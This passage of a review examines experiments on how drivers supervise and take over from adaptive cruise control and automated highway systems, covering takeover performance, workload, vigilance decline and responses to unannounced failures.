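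The participant's car travelled in the left-hand lane at either 129 or 153 km/h. It was the second in a string of three automated cars, and the gap to the car in front was as small as 2.2 metres. After at most a few minutes of automated driving, a message announced that the system would soon be unable to steer, to control speed, or to do either. The message came 20 seconds before the system gave up control, so today it would be called a takeover request with a time budget of 20 seconds.

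The driver then had to take over the missing function for 810 metres, most of it on a long left-hand bend. At 129 km/h, this took about 23 seconds. Each driver experienced only one kind of loss, but repeated it four times at different combinations of speed and gap.

Drivers did take over. Their steering, however, was much less accurate than the automation's:

| Who controlled what on the bend | Sideways drift over the bend | Distance from lane centre at the end |
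|---|---|---|
| System steered, driver controlled speed | 0.15 m to the left | 0.37 m to the left |
| Driver steered, system controlled speed | 0.66 m to the right | 0.56 m to the right |
| Driver did both | 0.76 m to the right | 0.85 m to the right |

A car 1.68 metres wide whose centre is 0.85 metres to the right of the middle of a 3.66-metre lane is 14 centimetres from the right-hand line. Since that was the average, some drivers may well have crossed the line. No barrier separated the automated lane from the ordinary traffic to its right. The Iowa researchers concluded that drivers could take over if they had adequate warning, but that highway planners should not narrow the lanes, as some hoped to do to fit in more automated traffic.

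The drivers viewed their own performance more favourably. They marked on a line how successfully they had filled in for the system, from 0 (very unsuccessful) to 103 (very successful), and the average was 71. Men found the task easier than women did, although both groups rated it on the easy side. Drivers' opinions of a takeover are therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

Thirty drivers could take control whenever they liked after the first message, and each made four such transfers. On 35 of the 120 drives, the driver waited until a second message announced that the system was giving up control. Eleven drivers did this at least once, and all of them took over after the second message. A long warning does not guarantee that a driver will use the time to settle into the task, because some people treat the last possible moment as the right time to take over.

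Drivers who controlled their own speed also slowed down, older ones more than younger ones. When they controlled both speed and steering, the older group averaged about 105 km/h regardless of the earlier automated speed. The younger group averaged 112 km/h after the slower automated speed and 129 km/h after the faster one. As a result, drivers who had taken over both functions reached the end of the stretch about five seconds later than they would have under automation. On a busy automated highway, this slowing would have disturbed the traffic behind.

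These numbers are weaker evidence about the effects of automation than they appear, because the Iowa researchers compared the drivers with the automatic steering but not with people who had driven manually up to the same bend at the same speed. The researchers thought the drivers very likely overshot the middle of the lane because they were going faster than they were used to. The instructions encouraged this speed by asking drivers to fill in for the system and try to keep their place in the string. Someone who had been steering by hand all along at 153 km/h might have drifted just as far.

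The experiment also could not test the risk of running into the car ahead. The researchers did not know how other drivers would adjust their speed, so they programmed the cars in front and behind to copy the participant's speed exactly. As a result, the gap to the car ahead never changed. The researchers recommended that any repeat of the experiment give the other cars speeds that did not depend on the participant's.

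In 1998, after a series of experiments on the automated highway, Levitan, Golembiewski and Bloomfield made the stricter proposal that drivers should have to pass a "readiness test", to show that they are alert, before they take control again. The system would have to keep driving until the test was complete, which is possible before a planned handover but not after an unannounced failure.

### A failure and a gust of wind

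Desmond, Hancock and Monette (1998) included a manual comparison, which the Southampton and Iowa experiments lacked. Each participant drove a simulator once by hand and once with an automated system in control. The system failed early, midway and late in the automated drive, and each time the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. The driver then had to steer by hand until the system came back. In the manual drive, gusts of wind pushed the car off course in the same direction and by the same amount.

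Drivers kept their lane better after a gust than after a failure of the automation. The car had moved by the same amount in both cases, so the difficulty of the disturbance cannot explain the difference. Drivers also reported more tiredness after both drives than before. The researchers concluded that designers should keep the driver involved in driving. Carsten and Nilsson report that the researchers considered this strategy better than total automation.

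The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A driver who is already steering when a gust strikes has hands on the wheel and a recent feel for how the car responds. After an automation failure, the driver has to regain both while the car is drifting. The result shows that drivers do worse when they have to take back control, but not how much of this is due to attention and how much to getting hands and eyes into place. It also can't show that total automation would be worse, because the driver of a totally automated car would not have to recover from anything.

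The role of fatigue is also uncertain. Both drives made people tired, so fatigue alone cannot explain why they recovered worse after automation. It may still have contributed, for instance if tired drivers make less effort when the task seems easy. De Winter and colleagues cite the experiment for the idea that people with little to do may lose motivation and become bored, but they left it out of their pooled workload figures. They excluded all studies whose published data were incomplete or selected for statistical significance.

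### A car ten centimetres ahead

de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, tested whether drivers would step in when an automated highway failed to deal with another car. Twenty people drove a simulated car both by hand and under automation. In the automated drives they followed other cars at a headway of 1 second or 0.25 seconds, or led a string themselves. At 100 km/h, a headway of 0.25 seconds is a gap of about 7 metres.

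Drivers rated their effort at 24 on a scale from 0 to 100 when they drove by hand and at 11 when the automation drove. Their average heart rate was almost the same, at 74.0 beats a minute by hand and 73.2 with the automation. Most preferred a 1-second gap to the car ahead, which would have cancelled part of the extra road capacity that automated highways were supposed to provide. They also disliked losing control over driving.

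The emergency came while the participant was leading a string of cars. Another car cut in only 10 centimetres ahead, and the automated system did not react, so the participant had to take over speed control to widen the gap. Ten of the 20 participants never pressed the brake.

Two cars travelling at exactly the same speed will not collide, even 10 centimetres apart. But if the car in front had braked at a moderate 3 m/s², the gap would have closed in about a quarter of a second, too quickly for anyone to react. The drivers' only protection was to open the gap straight away, and half of them did not.

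De Waard and colleagues took the result as a sign of complacency, or overreliance. Drivers rated this event as riskier than any other condition, which suggests that many who did nothing had recognised the danger. But they gave the ratings afterwards and may have seen the danger only in hindsight. Heart rate fell from 73.4 beats a minute before the event to a low of 71.9 during it. This could mean that drivers were not preparing to act, since preparation might be expected to raise heart rate, but the heart can also slow briefly when a person attends to something new.

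A driver who noticed the car but did not use the pedals may have been waiting for the system to restore the gap, as Nilsson believed her drivers did at the queue. Waiting was not obviously careless, because the participants had just spent time at gaps that no manual driver would accept, the system was supposed to manage those gaps, and they had no warning that it had failed. Moray and Inagaki's objection to calling drivers complacent applies, because the researchers did not establish how much monitoring the risk warranted.

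The researchers drew two conclusions for designers. Drivers who must be able to take over after a failure should not have a passive role while the system works. Drivers should also always be able to tell what state the automation is in, and failures should be conspicuous. The second recommendation resembles Norman's call for better feedback, and it would help even if drivers were waiting for the car to brake rather than daydreaming. A more active role might not help in that case, because a driver who is steering can still expect the car to brake by itself.

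The journal published comments on the study in the same issue. In *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (1999), de Waard and colleagues discussed the benefits of introducing automation gradually, the use of a simulator to study drivers' responses, and drivers' ability to reclaim control when the system does not detect an unexpected event.

The dispute over undetected events affects how much the experiment matters. If engineers could build a highway on which the system detected every car that cut in, it would be irrelevant that half of the drivers failed to brake. Cars on sale today do not detect every vehicle, as the Ford ACC's limit on stationary vehicles shows.

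It is harder to judge from this evidence whether gradual introduction helps. Drivers who moved from ACC to lane centring over several years would have time to learn each system's limits. But ACC is already an intermediate stage, and Nilsson's drivers crashed because they had learned from it that the car could cope. Gradual introduction helps only if drivers meet the limits often enough, and safely enough, to learn them.

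Nobody could ethically have tested a 10-centimetre gap on a highway, but drivers in a simulator know that no real car is ahead and may brake less readily than drivers who could be killed. If so, the results would exaggerate the number of drivers who do nothing. Simulator drivers may also pay more attention than they would alone on a familiar road, because they know that researchers are watching, and this would have the opposite effect.

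### How far the results agree

The experiments differ most in whether manual drivers faced an equivalent event, and this determines what each can say about automation.

| Experiment | What happened | Equivalent event in manual driving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | ACC did not respond to a stationary queue | Yes | 4 or 5 of 10 crashed with ACC, 1 of 10 without |
| Richardson and colleagues, Loughborough | Stationary queue after an hour's drive | Yes | Shorter time to collision with ACC |
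| Hogema and Janssen | ACC could not brake hard enough | Yes | Later reactions with ACC, mainly in early runs |
| Stanton, Young and McCaulder | ACC accelerated into the car ahead | No | 4 of 12 crashed |
| Federal Highway Administration | System gave back steering, speed or both | No | Drivers took over but drifted across the lane |
| Desmond, Hancock and Monette | Car drifted when automation failed | Yes, a gust of wind | Worse lane keeping after automation |
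| de Waard and colleagues | Car cut in 10 centimetres ahead | No | 10 of 20 did not brake |

All four experiments with a manual comparison found that drivers did worse with automation in at least one kind of emergency. The experiments came from different laboratories and used different simulators and failures, so a quirk of one simulator is unlikely to explain the pattern. Together they are much stronger evidence than Nilsson's handful of crashes. But drivers did not do worse with automation in every emergency, since Nilsson's ACC users did as well as the other drivers in two of her three situations.

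Warnings probably explain part of the variation. All the Iowa drivers took over when they had 20 seconds' notice, and Nilsson's ACC users avoided the hard-braking car when an alarm sounded. Drivers did much worse when the ACC ignored a queue or accelerated without a signal. But these situations also differed in other ways, since a car that brakes hard shows brake lights and quickly looks larger, whereas a distant queue is stationary. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers would have to stage the same failure with and without one.

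Researchers also can't tell from crash counts whether a driver was not looking or was looking and waiting for the car to act. Both explanations fit the crashes, and in the experiments of the 1990s researchers chose between them largely by interpretation.

Nor could any of them estimate how dangerous ACC or an automated highway would be on real roads. The number of crashes caused by failures depends on two quantities:

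crashes from failures = dangerous failures that drivers meet × share of drivers who do not recover

The experiments gave rough estimates of how often drivers could not recover when the automation failed, in situations that the researchers had designed to be difficult. They did not measure how often the automation would fail. If a third of drivers cannot recover from a failure, the system may still be safe if it fails once in a million journeys, and dangerous if it fails every week. To estimate the net effect on safety, researchers would also have to subtract the crashes that the automation prevents, for instance by keeping a longer gap than the driver would have chosen.

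The other common limitation was short exposure. Nilsson's and de Waard's participants drove for about an hour in total, and the Southampton students for about ten minutes. In 1999 Eugene Farber argued that a single drive in a highly automated car would not produce results representative of real automated driving. An hour is too short for drivers to lose their manual skills, the effect Bainbridge feared, and gives them little time to learn where the automation stops working. Years of ownership could weaken drivers' skills but also teach them the automation's limits, so estimates of how well drivers take over based on these early results could be too high or too low.

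## Experiments on workload and alertness

Researchers could not tell from the crashes in the first failure experiments what state drivers had been in a minute earlier, so they had to measure drivers while the automation was working properly. They wanted to know whether automation lowers workload and whether drivers become less alert the longer they supervise it.

### Steady traffic and braking traffic

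The early results on ACC conflicted. Nilsson's drivers gave almost the same NASA-TLX ratings with ACC as without it, and Ward, Fairclough and Humphreys found no difference on the same questionnaire in a 1995 field study. Students in the 1997 Southampton study seemed to have more attention to spare with ACC, but they had had more practice by the time they used it. Young and Stanton found no such increase in the same simulator in 2002.

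There was reason to expect no difference, because ACC replaces one task with another. Stanton and Young (2006), in *Automatic Intelligent Cruise Control*, noted that instead of braking, the driver has to check that the system has detected the vehicle ahead, has detected that it is slowing, and keeps a suitable gap while following it. They predicted that this extra mental work would cancel out the saving in physical work.

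They tested the prediction on 110 drivers in a simulator built around a Jaguar. Each driver made a 20-minute motorway journey by hand and another with ACC, in traffic of 800, 1,600 or 2,400 vehicles an hour. The prediction was wrong. Drivers rated their overall workload lower with ACC, and they gave lower scores for both mental and physical demand. They also reported more thoughts unrelated to driving.

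Young and Stanton had meanwhile looked into why ACC made no difference in their 2002 experiment. Steering might have taken so much attention that it hid any relief ACC gave. Or the task might have been too easy for ACC to help, because a driver following a car at a constant 112 km/h hardly has to adjust speed. In 2004 they published two experiments, each testing one of these explanations on 12 drivers.

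In one experiment, they removed the bends, so that drivers followed the steady car along a straight road. In the other, they kept the original mixture of bends and straights but made the car ahead brake firmly to about 48 km/h, without warning, and then speed up again. It did this every 37 seconds on average. Each driver spent ten minutes driving by hand, ten with ACC, ten with automatic steering, and ten with both systems. The researchers varied the order between drivers so that practice would not favour any condition. During each drive, people compared pairs of figures whenever they felt they had time, and afterwards they rated the driving alone on the NASA-TLX. De Winter and colleagues later collected the averages for three of the four conditions:

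| Car ahead | Measure | By hand | ACC | ACC and automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, straight road | Correct answers | 129.0 | 136.8 | 200.5 |
| Constant speed, straight road | Rated workload (0 to 100) | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| Repeated braking, some bends | Correct answers | 125.0 | 146.6 | 223.8 |
| Repeated braking, some bends | Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 47 | 12 |

With ACC, drivers following the steady car rated the journey 12 points easier but gave only 6% more correct answers, an increase that could be due to chance. When following the braking car, they rated the journey 14 points easier and gave 17% more correct answers, a statistically significant increase.

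Young and Stanton's explanation is that experienced drivers hold a steady speed without thinking about it, so ACC frees no attention when it takes over that job. Reacting to a car that keeps braking does require thought, so ACC frees attention when it does this for the driver.

Drivers can rate their workload lower even when automation frees none of their attention, because they know that the car is doing part of the work. The NASA-TLX also includes physical demand, which drops as soon as the driver's foot can rest. Young and Stanton cite a 1994 study by Liu and Wickens with a similar pattern, in which ratings depended on whether automation was present, while performance on a secondary task depended on whether the automated job had needed attention. The two measures do overlap, with a correlation of −0.60 on the straight road, so each accounted for about 36% of the variation in the other.

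The measures also gave different results in the experiment with the braking car. Drivers rated ACC alone and automatic steering alone as about equally demanding, but they gave more correct answers with automatic steering. Longer looks at the screen may explain some of the difference.

The evidence for Young and Stanton's explanation is weaker than the contrast between 6% and 17% suggests. With only 12 drivers, a rise of 6% could be a real but small effect. Their explanation requires the gain behind the braking car to be reliably larger than the gain behind the steady one, and they did not test that difference directly. The braking was also severe, more like motorway traffic about to jam than ordinary following. Consistent with this, they recommended ACC for busy British motorways, where speeds fluctuate, and considered conventional cruise control adequate for long, empty American highways.

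ACC freed drivers' attention, but they did not use it to steer better. They strayed out of their lane about as often as when driving by hand. When driving by hand behind the braking car, they left a longer gap so that they could smooth out its changes of speed instead of copying each one. Drivers can thus make their task easier, which complicates comparisons of workload even when everyone follows the same car.

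### Pooling the studies

In 2014, De Winter and colleagues combined 37 studies with 1,049 participants. In the 32 that used questionnaires, mean rated workload was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% for ACC, and 22.7% when the car controlled both speed and steering. They called the last of these "highly automated driving" whether or not the driver had to watch the road, so the 22.7% figure covers both Level 2 and Level 3.

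Drivers rated their workload lower with ACC than without it in 22 of 24 studies, and lower with both systems than when driving manually in all 15 studies that made that comparison. Nilsson's 20 drivers also fit this pattern. Their ratings differed by three points, close to the average difference of five, but the sample was too small to distinguish such an effect from chance.

Average scores on display tasks were 112% of the manual level with ACC and 261% when the car also steered, but the size of these increases is less certain than their direction. Eight of the 12 display studies came from Stanton, Young and their colleagues, who used the same figures task each time. Excluding the flawed 1997 experiment lowers the ACC average from 112% to 109%. The average for automated speed and steering includes a study of ten people who completed more than five times as many search tasks under automation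 as by hand. Without that study, the average falls from 261% to 228%.

Automation has shown no clear benefit on tasks that do not require looking at a screen. Nilsson and Nåbo tested drivers' memory over a hands-free telephone in 1996, and drivers with ACC judged 67.0 sentences correctly, compared with 67.3 for manual drivers. Merat and colleagues had 49 drivers play Twenty Questions and found no significant difference between manual driving and automated speed and steering. Few such studies exist, and they may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but they suggest that much of the gain on display tasks comes from drivers being free to look away from the road.

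That distinction affects how to read any claim that automation "frees attention". A driver with more thinking capacity to spare can use it to watch traffic more carefully, but a driver who mainly gains the freedom to look elsewhere may be less likely to notice a stopped car.

De Winter and colleagues point to several other limits. Almost all of the studies took place in simulators, and two-thirds used simulators that did not move. Participants drove for an hour on average, including training, and never for more than three. Some experimenters had everyone drive by hand first, so practice in the simulator could account for part of the difference. The average ratings also combine two questionnaires.

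The difference in workload between manual and automated driving also depends on the length of the drive. In experiments by Saxby and colleagues, people rated a ten-minute automated drive and a ten-minute manual drive as equally demanding. Over 50 minutes, they rated the automated drive as considerably less demanding, because manual driving had become more demanding while automated driving had not. Young and Stanton found a large difference within ten minutes, but their drivers had to follow another car closely and do a secondary task.

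### What drivers do with the freed attention

Automation can improve or worsen drivers' knowledge of what is around them, depending on what they do when they no longer have to control the car. In studies that de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers asked to look out for things generally saw more of them with automation. Ma and Kaber questioned drivers in a simulator about their surroundings, and those with ACC scored 83%, against 68% for manual drivers. In a real military convoy, drivers found 47% of the barrels, cones and other targets beside the road when the vehicle drove itself, and 39% when they drove by hand.

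When Barnard and Lai gave drivers visual tasks that took their eyes off the road, the advantage of automation reversed. People in an automated car noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars that suddenly appeared at the roadside, against 77% for manual drivers. Only six people took part, so the exact figures are unreliable, but people looking away from the road would be expected to notice less.

Jamson, Merat and colleagues, in *Fully-Automated Driving*, studied what drivers choose to do when nobody gives them a task. They put 49 people in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds for two motorway drives of about 45 minutes each, one by hand and one with automated speed and steering. Drivers could listen to the radio or watch films on a screen in the centre of the dashboard. The drivers played a film for 2.6% of the time when driving by hand and 32.5% when the car drove. The share of their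 gaze that fell on the middle of the road dropped from 74.5% in manual driving to 54.0% in automated driving.

Drivers using automation looked at the road more in heavy traffic than in light traffic, whereas manual drivers looked at it equally in both. But drivers using automation seldom took back control to overtake, so their average speed fell from 116 to 108 km/h.

These results are weak evidence of how a driver would behave in a Level 2 car, because Jamson and colleagues told people they could do whatever they liked when they felt it was appropriate. The experiment shows how strongly people are tempted to do other things when no rule, police officer or alarm discourages them.

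### Alertness over a long drive

The Leeds drivers also seemed less alert under automation. The share of time their eyelids covered their pupils, a common sign of drowsiness, rose from 1.8% to 3.8%, though the rise was smaller in heavy traffic. Looking down at a film also lowers the eyelids, so part of the rise might have come from watching the screen.

Drivers' average heart rate fell from 82.1 beats a minute in manual driving to 75.6 in automated driving. Jamson and colleagues say they counterbalanced the order of the drives, but de Winter and colleagues describe a 2012 paper from the same team, with almost identical figures for 49 drivers, and say that everyone in it drove by hand first. If so, part of the fall may be due to people getting used to the laboratory, since heart rate tends to drop as an experiment goes on. The remainder may come from moving the arms and legs less, since *Stress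 Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving* attributed higher heart rates in manual driving partly to physical activity.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested more directly whether drivers miss more hazards as a drive goes on. Participants supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, and their only job was to watch for hazards on the road. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly as the drive progressed.

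The three researchers then repeated the procedure with 60 drivers, whose average age was under 20, and varied how hard the monitoring task was. The car held 97 km/h on a straight, single-lane road in fog. Other cars waited at crossroads, each visible for about a third of a second. Most had stopped clear of the road, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. Drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one that stuck out.

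Half of the drivers passed a waiting car every two seconds, and the other half passed one every four seconds. Within each half, some drivers could predict which side the next car would be on, because the cars alternated between left and right, and others could not. Drivers detected fewer of the dangerous cars when cars appeared more often and when they could not predict the side. Detection also declined with time, nearly all of it between the first ten minutes and the second, a little earlier than in Mackworth's clock-watching experiment.

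Part of this decline occurred because drivers became less willing to press the button; they also raised fewer false alarms as the drive went on. This may be because one car in ten was dangerous during practice but only one in 19 was during the test. Drivers also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, by a measure that doesn't depend on how readily they pressed.

Greenlee and his colleagues concluded that monitoring overloads drivers and uses up their attention. Drivers' ratings support this. They rated their workload well above the middle of the NASA-TLX scale and were more distressed after the drive than before it. The effect of speeding up the stream of cars also supports the conclusion. However, the overload theory also predicts that detection should fall more steeply when the task is harder. Detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but the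 difference in slope was not statistically significant.

The task was also far busier than supervising a real car. Drivers passed a crossroads every 54 metres in the faster condition and had a dangerous car to report about every 37 seconds. A task this busy can hardly show whether drivers on an empty motorway suffer from having too little to do. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, argued that underload is the usual problem, because motorway driving with partial automation is monotonous and requires very little of the driver. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from Munich, likewise treats monotony and passive monitoring as another cause of lower vigilance, besides exhausted attention.

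Young and Stanton's drivers rated their workload at 12 out of 100 when the car controlled speed and steering, while Greenlee's rated theirs above 50. Both groups had the same formal role, but only Greenlee's had to find something difficult and report it. Supervising a car therefore seems much harder when drivers have to do it well than when nobody checks whether they are really doing it. A low rating from a Level 2 driver could mean that the job is light or that the driver has largely stopped doing it.

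Neither of the Greenlee experiments included manual driving, so some of the decline might have come from spending 40 dull minutes in a simulator. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) compared automated with manual driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, and found that vigilance declined more during automated driving. This makes the simulator evidence considerably stronger, because boredom with the laboratory should affect manual drivers as well.

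In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening, and gets worse as time passes". This claim goes further than the experiments support. People got worse at a hard detection task in a simulator, but the researchers noted that curved roads, dense traffic or attractive scenery might produce a different result.

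### Measurements on real motorways

In a pilot study, University of Utah researchers including Monika Lohani, Amy McDonnell and David Strayer recorded the heart activity and brain waves of 28 young drivers who had never used partial automation. The participants drove three cars on a flat, straight stretch of interstate highway. The researchers found no difference in these measures between manual and partially automated driving.

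Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) repeated the study on a larger scale in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*. They recruited 71 people aged 21 to 64, again newcomers to the technology, and each drove a Cadillac, a Nissan, a Tesla and a Volvo. Participants drove the same two highways both by hand and with the car controlling speed and steering, for about 20 minutes at a time. They kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road, and a researcher sat beside them.

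The team measured heart rate as a sign of general arousal, and the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises. It also measured response time with a task that does not require looking at a screen. A small motor on the driver's upper arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch on a finger as quickly as possible. Slower responses mean the drive is taking more attention or the driver is drowsy.

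None of the three measures differed significantly between manual and automated driving, in either age group or any of the cars. Since a weak test can miss a real difference, the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a model with an effect of automation and one without it. The data favoured the model without an effect by more than 100 to 1 on all three measures. This ratio depends partly on the effect size the researchers' model assumes, so it is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

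Subtracting a baseline may have hidden a difference in the heart measures. Lohani and colleagues used the first two minutes at full speed as the baseline for the following 18. This removes differences between people, but if the automation was already running during those two minutes, it would also remove any constant difference between the two kinds of driving. The response times to the vibrations were not adjusted this way, and they did not differ either.

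Other on-road evidence conflicts with this. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* cites an experiment by Biondi and colleagues in which drivers had a lower heart rate when using Tesla's Autopilot on a freeway than when driving by hand. That result could also be explained by drivers resting their limbs.

The Utah team later asked whether its measures were reliable enough to use on real roads. In *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024) compared each person's results across four occasions. Brain waves were the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by heart rate at 0.80 and response time to vibrations at 0.69. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, which suggests that each reflects a different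 aspect of mental demand.

High reliability here means that a person who has a fast pulse on one day tends to have one on another day. It does not mean that pulse changes with workload. A person's height, for example, can be measured very reliably but does not vary with workload. The weak correlations make it risky to conclude from any one of these measures that a driver is alert.

### Why the road and the simulator disagree

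The findings from Utah and from Greenlee's laboratory are less contradictory than their titles, because Greenlee's team counted missed hazards, while Lohani's team in Utah measured bodily arousal and the speed of responses to a vibration. Nobody in the Utah study had to find a hazard that the automation had missed. A driver with a normal pulse who responds promptly to every vibration could still overlook a car sticking out of a side road.

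The Utah drives were also shorter, at 18 minutes against 40, but this is a weaker explanation than it seems. In Greenlee's second experiment, detection fell mainly between the first and second ten minutes, so a similar decline should have begun before the end of a Utah drive. Lohani and colleagues found that time explained no significant part of the variation in their measures.

The vibration task may itself have kept the drivers alert, as the underload theory would predict, because they had to respond to about 270 prompts in each 18-minute drive, whether manual or automated. The Utah drivers also had their hands on the wheel, a stranger in the passenger seat, real traffic around them and a real risk of injury. Greenlee's drivers sat in a dark room, in simulated fog, and could not crash. However, people can also become drowsy in a real car, at least on a closed track with no other traffic.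 In a test-track experiment in Japan, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car, even though the researchers had told them that its steering might fail.

Cabrall et al. (2016) reviewed experiments on vigilance in driving and found that these experiments had little in common with the laboratory tasks on which the theory of the vigilance decrement is based. They also found major differences in instructions and surroundings between simulator and road studies. Simulator participants typically have a defined signal to report, while participants on the road mainly have to drive safely, so road studies may have no score that could decline.

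Newer work has not yet closed this gap. *Mind the road* (2025), also a simulator study, was designed to compare brain waves during manual and partially automated driving, and their changes over time, in 28 participants. It used two sets of recording equipment, including a new mobile system that could make such measurements easier in a moving car. The study's starting assumption was that partial automation reduces vigilance because drivers are less engaged, the underload account that Greenlee's team had rejected for its own task.

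Familiarity with the car may matter as much as the setting. Lohani and colleagues tested only newcomers, who may concentrate hard because they do not yet know what the car will do, and they warned that experienced users might respond differently. They cite an earlier study in which automation lowered the workload of experienced drivers but made no difference for inexperienced ones. De Winter and colleagues describe a similar contrast with ACC. People who had used it before rated their workload at 8%, compared with 17% for people who had not. They also cite a study of commuters in real cars on their usual route to work, who rated their workload at 34% when driving by hand and 14% with ACC. Those drivers were closer to ordinary owners than anyone in the Utah or Greenlee experiments, and they reported a larger reduction in workload than the average ACC user in a simulator.

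## Experiments with failures that come without warning

Low workload endangers drivers only if it makes them respond worse when the automation fails. To test whether it does, researchers since 2000 have returned to the unannounced-failure experiments of the 1990s with larger groups and better controls. They have also compared different kinds of failure and filmed drivers' eyes and hands in the last seconds before a crash.

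### Too little braking, or none

Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013), in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*, tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator with a Volvo S80 cab. (The lead author is Josef Nilsson; Lena Nilsson ran the 1995 experiment with the stationary queue.) The drivers were 25 to 59 years old, and none regularly used ACC. They followed another car at up to 110 km/h on a rural highway, with the ACC set to a headway of two seconds.

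The ACC then failed in one of four ways. It accelerated for no reason, did not brake when the car ahead braked, braked too weakly, or followed the car ahead past the 110 km/h limit, up to 150 km/h. Each driver experienced two of these failures and drove through the same scene with a working ACC before each one. In both braking scenes, the car ahead braked to a standstill at 3.9 m/s², about half of what hard braking can achieve. The researchers did not tell the drivers beforehand that the ACC would fail.

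When the ACC did not brake at all, 3 of 22 drivers (14%) ran into the car ahead, compared with 9 of 21 (43%) when it braked too weakly. The difference is surprising because weak braking gave drivers much longer to act. The result needs repeating, though, because chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 5% of the time if the type of failure made no difference.

A rough calculation shows how much longer, assuming that the weakened ACC slowed the car at a steady 2.3 m/s². A driver who did nothing would hit the car ahead after nearly 9 seconds, at 37 km/h, which is close to what the researchers reported. The first three rows below come from this calculation and the last two from the experiment.

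| | ACC did not brake | ACC braked too weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Gap 3 seconds after the car ahead began braking | 43 m | 54 m |
| Time to collision at that moment | 3.7 s | 11 s |
| Last moment at which hard braking would prevent a crash | 4 s | 8 s |
| Drivers who crashed | 3 of 22 | 9 of 21 |
| Average impact speed | 82 km/h | 36 km/h |

After three seconds, the driver whose ACC was not braking was closing on the car ahead at 42 km/h. The driver with weak braking was closing at 18 km/h and was still 2.3 seconds behind, slightly more than the headway the ACC was supposed to keep. That driver could also feel the car slowing down.

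Nilsson and colleagues believe this misled drivers into thinking the ACC was working, and that they realised too late how weakly it was braking. The experiment's design probably strengthened the effect, since each driver had just watched a working ACC stop the car in the same scene.

Weak braking was still the milder failure by other measures. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 82 km/h releases about five times as much energy as one at 36 km/h. Drivers who avoided a crash also kept a larger margin when the ACC braked weakly than when it did not brake. Requiring a faulty ACC to do nothing might therefore lead to fewer but worse crashes. The researchers suggested that the ACC should keep braking as hard as it can and make the failure obvious to the driver, but they could not test this because none of their drivers got a warning.

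The researchers analysed the runs of 21 Swedish drivers whose ACC accelerated, and none of them hit the car ahead. In the Southampton experiment of 1997, a third of the students did. The Swedish drivers had ten seconds to act and, unlike the students, could feel the acceleration. But three more drivers steered or braked so violently that the simulator shut itself down, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. A driver who loses control on a real highway has not coped with the failure, so leaving these three out makes the result look better than it was.

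Drivers were slowest to respond when the ACC exceeded the speed limit. Eight of 22 did nothing within 30 seconds, and those who did act took 15 seconds on average. This failure did not shorten the gap to the car ahead, so some drivers may have noticed the speed and not minded it.

### Why drivers steer

Of the 52 drivers who avoided a crash in the three more dangerous failures, 40 changed lane and only 12 slowed down. Nilsson and colleagues cite a similar result from Park, Sung and Lee, who in 2006 simulated an ACC that did not slow for a braking car. In that experiment 85% of drivers steered, 50% braked, and 30% crashed.

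The Swedish researchers suggested that drivers steer because ACC leaves the steering to them, whereas braking means taking back a task they have handed over. A later test-track experiment by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), reported in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, counts against this. Drivers had to avoid a stationary object in a car that also steered itself. All 55 who avoided it steered, and only six of them also braked.

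A simpler explanation is that drivers can still avoid a crash by steering when it is too late to brake, and the next lane was usually free. The Swedish drivers had spent the drive overtaking slower cars, and a faster car passed them only about every two minutes. On a crowded motorway, some of the 40 who changed lane would have had another car beside them.

### More automation and slower reactions

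If drivers lose track of the traffic when they hand over one task, they should do worse after handing over two. *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures* (Strand, Nilsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this with 36 people in a moving simulator. They drove with either ACC alone or automated speed and steering, and then the automation lost some or all of its braking. Drivers performed worse with more automation, as Endsley and Kiris's work on navigation decisions would predict.

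They also handled a complete loss of braking worse than a partial one, the opposite of what the 2013 crash counts suggest. The two experiments conflict less on safety margins, because the time to collision in 2013 also fell lower when the ACC did not brake at all. It is still uncertain whether drivers are more likely to miss a complete or a partial loss of braking.

Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked under two levels of automation in a simulator. Their reaction times were much longer than those in earlier experiments on manual driving. Joost de Winter of Delft and three Southampton researchers later put the reaction time at 3.5 seconds for an unexpected automation failure. They compared this with the averages in a review by Marc Green, which were 0.7 seconds when drivers fully expect to brake and 1.5 seconds when an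 object suddenly enters the road.

At 110 km/h, a car covers 107 metres in 3.5 seconds. In the Swedish scene where the ACC did not brake, a driver who took that long would have had half a second to spare. But Young and Stanton's manual drivers were tested in other experiments with different emergencies, so the emergencies, rather than the automation, may explain part of the difference.

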